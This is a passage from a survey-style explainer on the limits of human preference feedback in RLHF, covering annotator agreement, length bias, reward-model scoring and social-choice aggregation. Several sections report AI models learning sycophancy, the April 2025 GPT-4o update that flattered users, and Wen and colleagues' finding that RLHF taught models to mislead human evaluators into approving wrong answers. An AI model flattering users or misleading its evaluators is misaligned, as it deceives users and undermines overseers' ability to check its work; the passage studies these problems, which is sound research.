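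Earlier versions of the dataset show how much kappa can change between collection and release. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings started at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), it was 0.843 after the outlier filter and 0.878 after ties were also removed. Some of this improvement comes from quality control and some from discarding disagreement, but kappa doesn't show how much comes from each.

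### Random error and shared bias

Agreement also says little about whether annotators are right. If every annotator always chose the longer answer, they would agree perfectly.

Suppose that 80% of people truly prefer A to B. The other 20% may have different tastes, which is a separate problem. If annotators are tired and 20% of their labels flip at random, A wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of comparisons, and its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 18. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs $(30/18)^2$, or about 2.8, times as many. For the lead to equal two standard errors, the developer needs about 31 labels instead of 11.

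Now suppose nobody is tired, but 40% of annotators always pick the longer answer, which is B. The remaining 60% still choose A four times out of five, so A wins only $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of the comparisons.

| Labels for the pair | Chance that the majority picks A, no errors | With 20% random flips | With 40% always choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 34% |
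| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

A reward model is trained on many thousands of pairs of answers, even though nobody buys 1,001 labels for any one pair. If length sways annotators in most of those pairs, a larger dataset only makes the preference for length clearer.

### Agreeing with the user

Lambert notes that developers can detect a bias towards length or formatting fairly easily and correct for it in training. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth, is harder to detect because agreement is often appropriate.

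Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Annotators were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

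Optimisation can turn a small bias in the comparisons into a large one in the policy. If sycophantic answers win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores them 0.24 higher. If the reference policy is sycophantic half the time, the optimal policy for those scores is sycophantic 62% of the time when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5, and 92% when it is 0.1. The annotators' preference made the policy more sycophantic and the KL coefficient determined by how much, so it makes little sense to attribute the increase of 42 percentage points to either alone.

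The evidence from real training is less clear. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, changing an answer to suit the user's opinion and repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating mistakes became more common, as did giving warmer feedback on work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational and often does not show whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

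Sharma and colleagues also tested reward models and people on 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the persuasive answer below a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the questions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer rather than from enjoying the agreement. The researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so the rates are not typical of ordinary data.

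*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. For three human datasets, an LLM grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The first column of figures below leaves out pairs in which the answers were equally agreeable. The other two give the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

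| Dataset | Wins for the more agreeable answer | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The 59% preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is not far from Sharma and colleagues' result, but much of it was for agreeing with people who were right. This weakens the simple theory that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. The data could still contribute to the problem because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a reward model trained on many examples of agreement with valid claims might learn that agreement is good in general.

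Chatbot Arena stands out for invalid moral claims. Its voters are users of a public website who compare answers to their own prompts, whereas HH-RLHF used crowd workers paid to act as users, and Community Alignment used annotators recruited in five countries to study diverse values. The prompts and models also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own question. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with raising the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

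### Errors that training makes harder to see

Annotators' error rate can rise as the policy changes, although the examples with tired annotators and long answers hold it fixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24 points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

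Annotators can check only so much in a few minutes, and training produces answers that exploit this limit. A developer who measures annotators' accuracy on the model's early answers could therefore overestimate their accuracy on later ones. With unlimited time or better tools, the same annotators might have caught many of the errors they missed.

The problem will also go unnoticed if the same annotators supply the training labels and judge the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called this practice "perilous".

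### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, four days after starting the rollout.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

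OpenAI's checks before release had a similar gap, since they included no deployment test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals.

This is strong evidence that a plausible source of feedback can pass a developer's checks and still help produce a bad model. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed them one at a time. Nothing in its account suggests that the optimiser malfunctioned.

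### Better labels and what they gained

Replacing a single overall judgement with separate ratings can improve labels. *HelpSteer2* asked annotators to score each answer on helpfulness and several other attributes. A separate score for correctness would stop the storage tips in answer B from hiding its false claim about bread. But the annotator would still need to know that the claim was false, and someone would have to decide how to weight the scores. The rise in kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 came from reviewing the ratings, not from separating them.

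Expert annotators address the missing knowledge more directly. Reward models trained on Wang and colleagues' data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which test whether a model can pick the better answer. The previous best results were about ten points lower. The annotators' expertise may explain part of the gain, but the new dataset also had different prompts, more varied answers and stricter filtering.

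Cleaning up existing data costs less. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model's scores matched the stored label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes. Still, a new mixture assembled using its scores and ratings of prompt quality was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

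The developer's choice of which answers to pair also matters. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained policies with DPO on 21 different pairings. One Llama model had a win rate of 48.2% on an instruction-following test when the preferred answer scored two standard deviations above average and the rejected answer two below. The win rate was 34.6% when the rejected answer instead scored one standard deviation above average. Both pairings were labelled correctly according to the reward model, but the policy learned less from answers that were closer in quality.

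Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a comparison depends on the model as well as the label, because a pair that helped one model could harm another. They estimated how training on each pair would affect performance on separate validation data. Pairs with low estimates were often noisy or ambiguous, and those with the highest estimates led the model to overfit, so the middle group worked best. They then selected pairs using approximations to this measure that needed less compute. Training on the selected 50% to 64% of the data improved win rates by an average of 13.6% over training on all of it.

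The same comparison can be good data for one training run and bad data for another, so it is hard to blame the limits of RLHF on bad data alone.

### Asking AI models to help

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. Their annotators checked an initial set of pairs using search engines, LLMs and code execution, but made the final decisions themselves. The team then trained a reward model on LLM labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs.

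For each pair that the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved eight similar pairs from a pool of unchecked data. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, down to one at 90% confidence. LLMs labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. In a second stage, reward models and LLMs checked the remaining data without human help. The team kept 26 million of 40 million pairs across both stages.

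The smallest model trained on the result, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2 scored by the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 75.2, above the 73.8 of the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, which had 70 billion. The new models also started from newer language models, so the labels may not fully explain these scores. Liu and colleagues also warn that earlier reward models' gains on the popular RewardBench test often failed to carry over to other benchmarks.

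Developers can also leave the labelling entirely to an LLM judge. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, labels derived from an LLM matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an LLM matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. These figures do not show that the LLM is a better judge than a person, because a majority is less noisy than an individual and so easier to agree with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring both LLM labels and crowd workers' labels against those of human coders. Across tasks from 14 papers, the LLM labels averaged 0.33 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa, and the crowd workers' labels averaged 0.20. However, those tasks involved general text annotation rather than preferences between answers.

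Disagreement among LLM judges can flag doubtful labels. In a study of grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), unanimous LLM labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time and split labels 57.9%, though the human check covered only 100 pairs. Unanimous labels can still be wrong, because a vote cannot remove an error that all the judges make. High agreement also doesn't mean that the judges are detecting fine differences. LLM judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) agreed with one another 78% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.39, which suggests that chance would have produced much of the agreement.

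Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, the annotator for several well-known datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and used GRPO to train a small Llama model on them. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that suppressed the same values. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result shows that rubrics can increase sycophancy but not that they typically do.

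### How far noisy labels can go

Those who see the optimiser as the bottleneck can reply that developers have made large gains with labels no better than these. Ouyang and colleagues used annotators who disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and still produced a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model that people preferred to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. People who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The InstructGPT models also made things up less often on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to the text provided. They did so 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

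GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve, and some of the improvement came from example answers that annotators wrote before any reinforcement learning. But later work on models that already follow instructions supports the general point. Djuhera and colleagues compared all five datasets on a Llama model and a Qwen model, and training on any of them raised both models' average benchmark scores, even with the dubious labels included. None of Xiao and colleagues' 21 pairings left a model worse than it started.

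The arithmetic supports this reply when labelling errors are random. When A's share of the labels falls from 80% to 68%, the difference between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still leads. A developer with enough labels to estimate that difference accurately can get the same policy as clean labels would give by reducing the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.27. But if 40% of annotators always choose the longer answer, B, then B has the higher score, and every positive value of $\beta$ leaves A less common than it was before training.

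## Turning comparisons into a reward score

Even with perfect labels, a developer has to turn choices between pairs of answers into a score for any single answer, including answers no annotator has seen. This step loses some information, and some of the scores are guesses.

### Fitting the score

To adapt a language model for scoring, developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the result in terms familiar to statisticians. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its features $h(x,y)$, and the new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B are then

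$$w^\top\big(h(x,A) - h(x,B)\big)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. If the features stayed fixed, fitting $w$ would be logistic regression on the differences between answers. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so the features change too.

Anything the two answers share cancels out of this formula. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons carry no information about how much politeness is worth. The two answers always share a prompt, so the zero point for each prompt's scores is arbitrary. A developer could add five points to every answer about bread and subtract five from every answer about tax, and the model would fit the comparisons equally well.

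Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does no harm in principle if the policy gives single answers, because the best policy stays the same. GRPO also removes the added amount when it subtracts the group's average. The added amount matters more if the developer uses scores to decide which answers are good enough to show a user or keep as training data, because a score of 3 could belong to the better of two excellent answers or the less bad of two wrong ones.

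The label also doesn't record why an annotator preferred an answer. An annotator might pick the short answer about bread because it is correct or because it is short. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with whichever features best separate preferred answers from rejected ones across the dataset. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators wrote down their reasons, but the standard loss doesn't use them.

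### Three answers in a cycle

Giving each answer a single score ranks the answers, but people's choices do not always fit a ranking. For example, an annotator who compares answers in pairs on accuracy, clarity and useful tips, and always picks the one that is better on two of the three, may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Useful tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
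| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose an annotator compares answers on accuracy, clarity and tips, and follows the sensible rule of preferring whichever is better on two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tips, and C beats A on clarity and tips. Scores that matched these choices would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. A group can produce the same pattern even if each member ranks the answers consistently.

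The Bradley–Terry model still assigns scores when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. The best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 60% | 43% |
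| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The model predicts two of the three majorities wrongly. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 93% of the time, although most annotators prefer C to A. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimates of the same scores more precise. A larger network would not help, because the scores in this example could already take any values.

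It is hard to measure how common cycles are from ordinary datasets. A dataset with two answers per prompt cannot contain one. Rankings like InstructGPT's can't show a cycle in one person's judgements, because each annotator has to put the answers in order.

A pairwise preference model avoids the problem by taking both answers as input and predicting which one people will prefer. It can store all three percentages, but it gives the developer no score to maximise. One solution is to treat training as a game between two policies and look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives A and B 20% of the time each and C 60%. Training is harder because the policy has to improve against an opponent that also changes. This method still has no zero point, so if all three answers are wrong, the equilibrium is a mixture of wrong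 answers.

### Judging a step by where it leads

In early work on RLHF, people often compared short clips of an agent's behaviour in a game or simulation. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the clip ends before the crash.

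They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Without chance events, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward an ideal agent could still earn from that point. Suppose every step costs one point. Two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so the standard model expects people to be indifferent. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

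Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas unlimited comparisons based on total reward sometimes would not. In a simple grid-based task, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the total-reward model, and policies trained with it tended to match people's preferences better.

This helps much less with single chatbot answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that the two models are equivalent when both clips have the same starting point, finish the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one question about bread meet those conditions. In a longer conversation the models can differ, since a clarifying question may be worth little now but lead to a better answer later.

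The 2023 paper also argues that if people judge by regret, what developers call a reward is closer to an advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action always has an advantage of 0, but learned scores may not keep that zero point. If the scores around a loop then add up to more than zero, an agent that maximises its total score can gain by repeating the loop. An arbitrary zero point can therefore cause problems over many steps, even though it is harmless in a single answer.

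### Recording the reason

Rubrics restore some of the missing reasons. A developer might give five points for the correct claim about bread, two for explaining it and one for storage tips, so the confident wrong answer would earn only one point. Rubric scores can also show that both answers are bad, but they force answers into an order, as other scores do. A grader can also apply a good rubric badly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests rubric-based judges and sorts their failures by type, with one category for errors that the rubric did not cause.

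Another option is a grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can work through a calculation or check a claim, whereas a standard reward model gives a score immediately. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of grader on 1,865 prompts. For most of these, the grader had to find the one good answer among four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, chose correctly on 89.8% of maths prompts, against 77.6% for the highest-ranked standard reward model, which had 8 billion parameters. On prompts that tested whether an answer stayed on topic, Gemini scored 80.5% and the standard model 98.4%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the maths result to reasoning alone. Malik and colleagues also found that language models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 often gave several of them the same rating, and an optimiser can't use tied ratings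 to favour one answer over another.

### Scoring answers that nobody compared

Even a well-designed score has to work on answers outside its training data, because the policy's answers become less like the ones annotators compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark's stored answers may therefore be misleading.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers, and that unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy more. This larger drop is worse for RLHF because training is meant to change the policy's answers, even if the developer keeps the prompts fixed.

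The choice of training data can matter a great deal. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two public sets of comparisons. It scored 74.3% on factual questions and 71.3% on staying on topic with the Tulu data, compared with 62.9% and 93.7% with the Skywork data. The datasets differ in size and labelling as well as coverage, so the 11-point difference on factual questions is only a rough guide to how much poor coverage lowers scores.

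Reward models are also poor at distinguishing between answers from the same policy, which RLHF requires them to do. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 32 answers to each prompt from one language model and used programs to check which were correct. The best reward model chose a correct answer over an incorrect one 69% of the time, averaged over five subjects. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so 44% of the time and a 340-billion-parameter one 49%, no better than chance.

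Developers can improve coverage without buying more labels. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) represent possible answers as points in a network. Some links come from comparisons and others from similarities the language model has already learned. To judge two answers that nobody compared, the reward model in effect follows a path of links between them, and each link adds uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues shortened these paths by generating answers as a branching tree, so that many shared the same opening text. Policies based on these comparisons won an average of 65% of contests against the baselines across three tasks.

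### Whether benchmark scores predict the policy

Developers would like to choose a reward model without training a policy on each candidate. *RewardBench* (2024) offered a test that takes little compute, using prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the better answer above three worse ones instead of one. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

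RewardBench 2 scores are a good guide to best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick from 16 answers per prompt, and the resulting performance correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. They then used PPO to train a policy on 17 of the reward models, starting from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward model's starting model and comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
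|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu data with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The Llama reward model had the best benchmark score and the best result with best-of-16, but PPO barely improved the policy trained on it. Changing the KL coefficient did not close the gap. The Skywork-only model had a smaller problem, which Malik and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its training prompts and those used for PPO. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family of models. This might contribute to the Llama result, though they did not test this. They cite evidence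 that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy.

The reward models that matched the policy in both respects scored from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the PPO results they produced all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model barely improved the results. This fits a bottleneck somewhere after the reward model, but the nine tests may also have missed improvements in the policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation.

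Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference between best-of-N and PPO in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold judge, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, they measured how much of the gain from optimising against the gold judge remained when they optimised against the proxy instead. The rank correlation between this measure and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty.

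Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N performance in maths, but only at 0.15 with PPO performance. Rewriting the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO. Testing on answers from the model to be optimised did not consistently help, which counts against the simplest version of the argument about coverage. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative tests paired a top answer with a middling one, perhaps because PPO moves the policy further towards the top. Wen and colleagues also found that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to different degrees of overoptimisation. These results come from flipped labels and artificial judges, so they may understate the harm from biases that people share.

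Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to choose better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of one Llama model on each set of choices with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models. Reward models' scores on the team's own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the final rankings. The correlation was negative for the original RewardBench, so among these leading reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce less popular policies.

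With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics against the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlation is probably inflated by chance. Their test data came from earlier Chatbot Arena votes, so the benchmark and the final evaluation both reflected the preferences of one website's users. A reward model's scores in its weaker subjects predicted the outcome better than its average did, possibly because training exploits weak spots, which suggests that it is useful to check those subjects separately.

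### Larger models and more data

Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same combined dataset. These are the scores for versions based on Llama Instruct models.

| Subject | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 86.5 |
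| Equally good answers | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 |

The last subject tests whether a model gives correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow, roughly equal scores and wrong answers lower ones. The larger model did better on this subject and on facts and maths, but not on following precise instructions, safety or staying on topic. The team tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so these figures may underestimate how much size helps.

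The choice of starting model sometimes mattered more than size. A reward model built on the plain 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64.9. Starting from the Instruct version instead added 7.9 points, more than twice the gain from moving to 70 billion parameters. In maths, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both 70-billion-parameter ones.

More data helped too, particularly when it came from a different source. The Tulu set has about 270,000 comparisons and the Skywork set about 80,000. The Qwen model averaged 63.7 when trained on Tulu, 64.5 on Skywork and 73.3 on both. The Llama Instruct model scored only 2.3 points higher with both sets than with the better one alone. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although developers have usually stopped after one for fear of overfitting.

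A larger, more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the least popular of the nine policies. That policy ranked slightly below the untrained Llama model, though the difference was within the margin of error. In another family of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the 20-billion-parameter one.

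### Which errors belong to the feedback

One way to classify an error is by whether it would remain with unlimited comparisons of the same kind and a reward model large enough to fit them. Mistakes about facts and arithmetic would often disappear. The 70-billion-parameter model made fewer of them than the smaller model did with the same labels, so the smaller model's extra mistakes were modelling errors.

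Comparisons don't show whether a response is good or bad in absolute terms, or why an annotator preferred it. These are limits of the feedback, because a developer who wants this information has to ask annotators for something else, such as a rating on a fixed scale or a separate judgement of correctness. Preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score can represent a cycle, but a pairwise model could learn it from the existing comparisons, so this limit comes from how the developer represents the feedback.

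Even with unlimited comparisons, coverage depends on which answers are compared. If they all come from the old policy, and that policy almost never wrote long lists of storage tips, even a huge dataset might provide little evidence about how to score such lists. A larger reward model might estimate their scores more accurately, but it would still have little data on them. Online RLHF instead sends the new policy's answers to annotators, so the developer has to keep buying comparisons as the policy changes.

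## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Fresh comparisons keep a reward model up to date with the policy, but they come from people who may want different things. A standard dataset doesn't identify who made each comparison, so the reward model learns one score per answer from everyone's choices combined. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question for social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. In that theory's terms, a developer who fits a single reward model is choosing a voting rule.

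### Pooled comparisons as a vote

The rule is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. In an election it gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. For chatbot answers, it is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to its opponent:

$$B(a) = \sum_b D(b)\,P(a \succ b)$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to an opponent $b$, weighted by $D(b)$, how often $b$ appears as the opponent. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

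Halpern and colleagues give a short version. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. For answer $a$, this means that

$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b D(b)\,P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for $a$ against an average opponent, and the right side is the actual win rate, $B(a)$. The prediction rises with $r(a)$, so a higher score always means a higher Borda count. In the earlier cycle example, A won 60% of its comparisons on average, C 50% and B 40%, and their fitted scores follow the same order.

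The Borda count can depend on answers that nobody would choose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Suppose that 55% prefer the secular reply, A, to the religious reply, B. With only these two in the dataset, A gets the higher score. The developer then adds C, a clumsier version of B, and the 55% rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 45% rank them B, C, A. B now gets the highest score because everyone ranks it above C, even though most people still prefer A to B.

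| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (religious) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (clumsier copy of B) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B's fitted score is now 0.53 higher than A's, although nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers A to both alternatives. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in real data, because language models often phrase the same answer in different ways.

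Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards tactical voting. If the 55% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 45% and A would win.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests here, so replacing the votes reverses the result, even though it looks like data cleaning.

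Switching to another rule can't remove every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule must handle any set of individual rankings and produce a consistent collective ranking. It must follow unanimous preferences, and it must rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two. The Borda count breaks the last condition, which is why C could affect the contest between A and B.

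*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a set of 23 rankings of three options from which three established voting rules pick three different winners. One of them, the Borda rule, picks the option with the fewest first places, six out of 23, because most of the other voters rank it second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour compromise options may help explain why some models sound like "the safe average", though safety training could have the same effect.

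### A minority with more at stake

Comparisons also record which answer people prefer much better than how much they care. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A by 3 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 10, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 57% of comparisons:

$$0.6 \times \sigma(3) + 0.4 \times \sigma(-10) \approx 0.57$$

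The reward model therefore scores A 0.29 higher than B. But B's average utility is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$ units higher than A's. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, optimising for these two scores produces very different policies.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of A, pooled comparisons | Share of A, average utility as the score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% |
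| 1 | 57% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | under 0.1% |

Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the 57%. A better optimiser gets closer to the optimal policy for those scores, which approaches always giving A as $\beta$ falls. The labels are correct and the reward model fits them perfectly, so the whole loss comes from the target.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but a few may miss information they needed to afford college.

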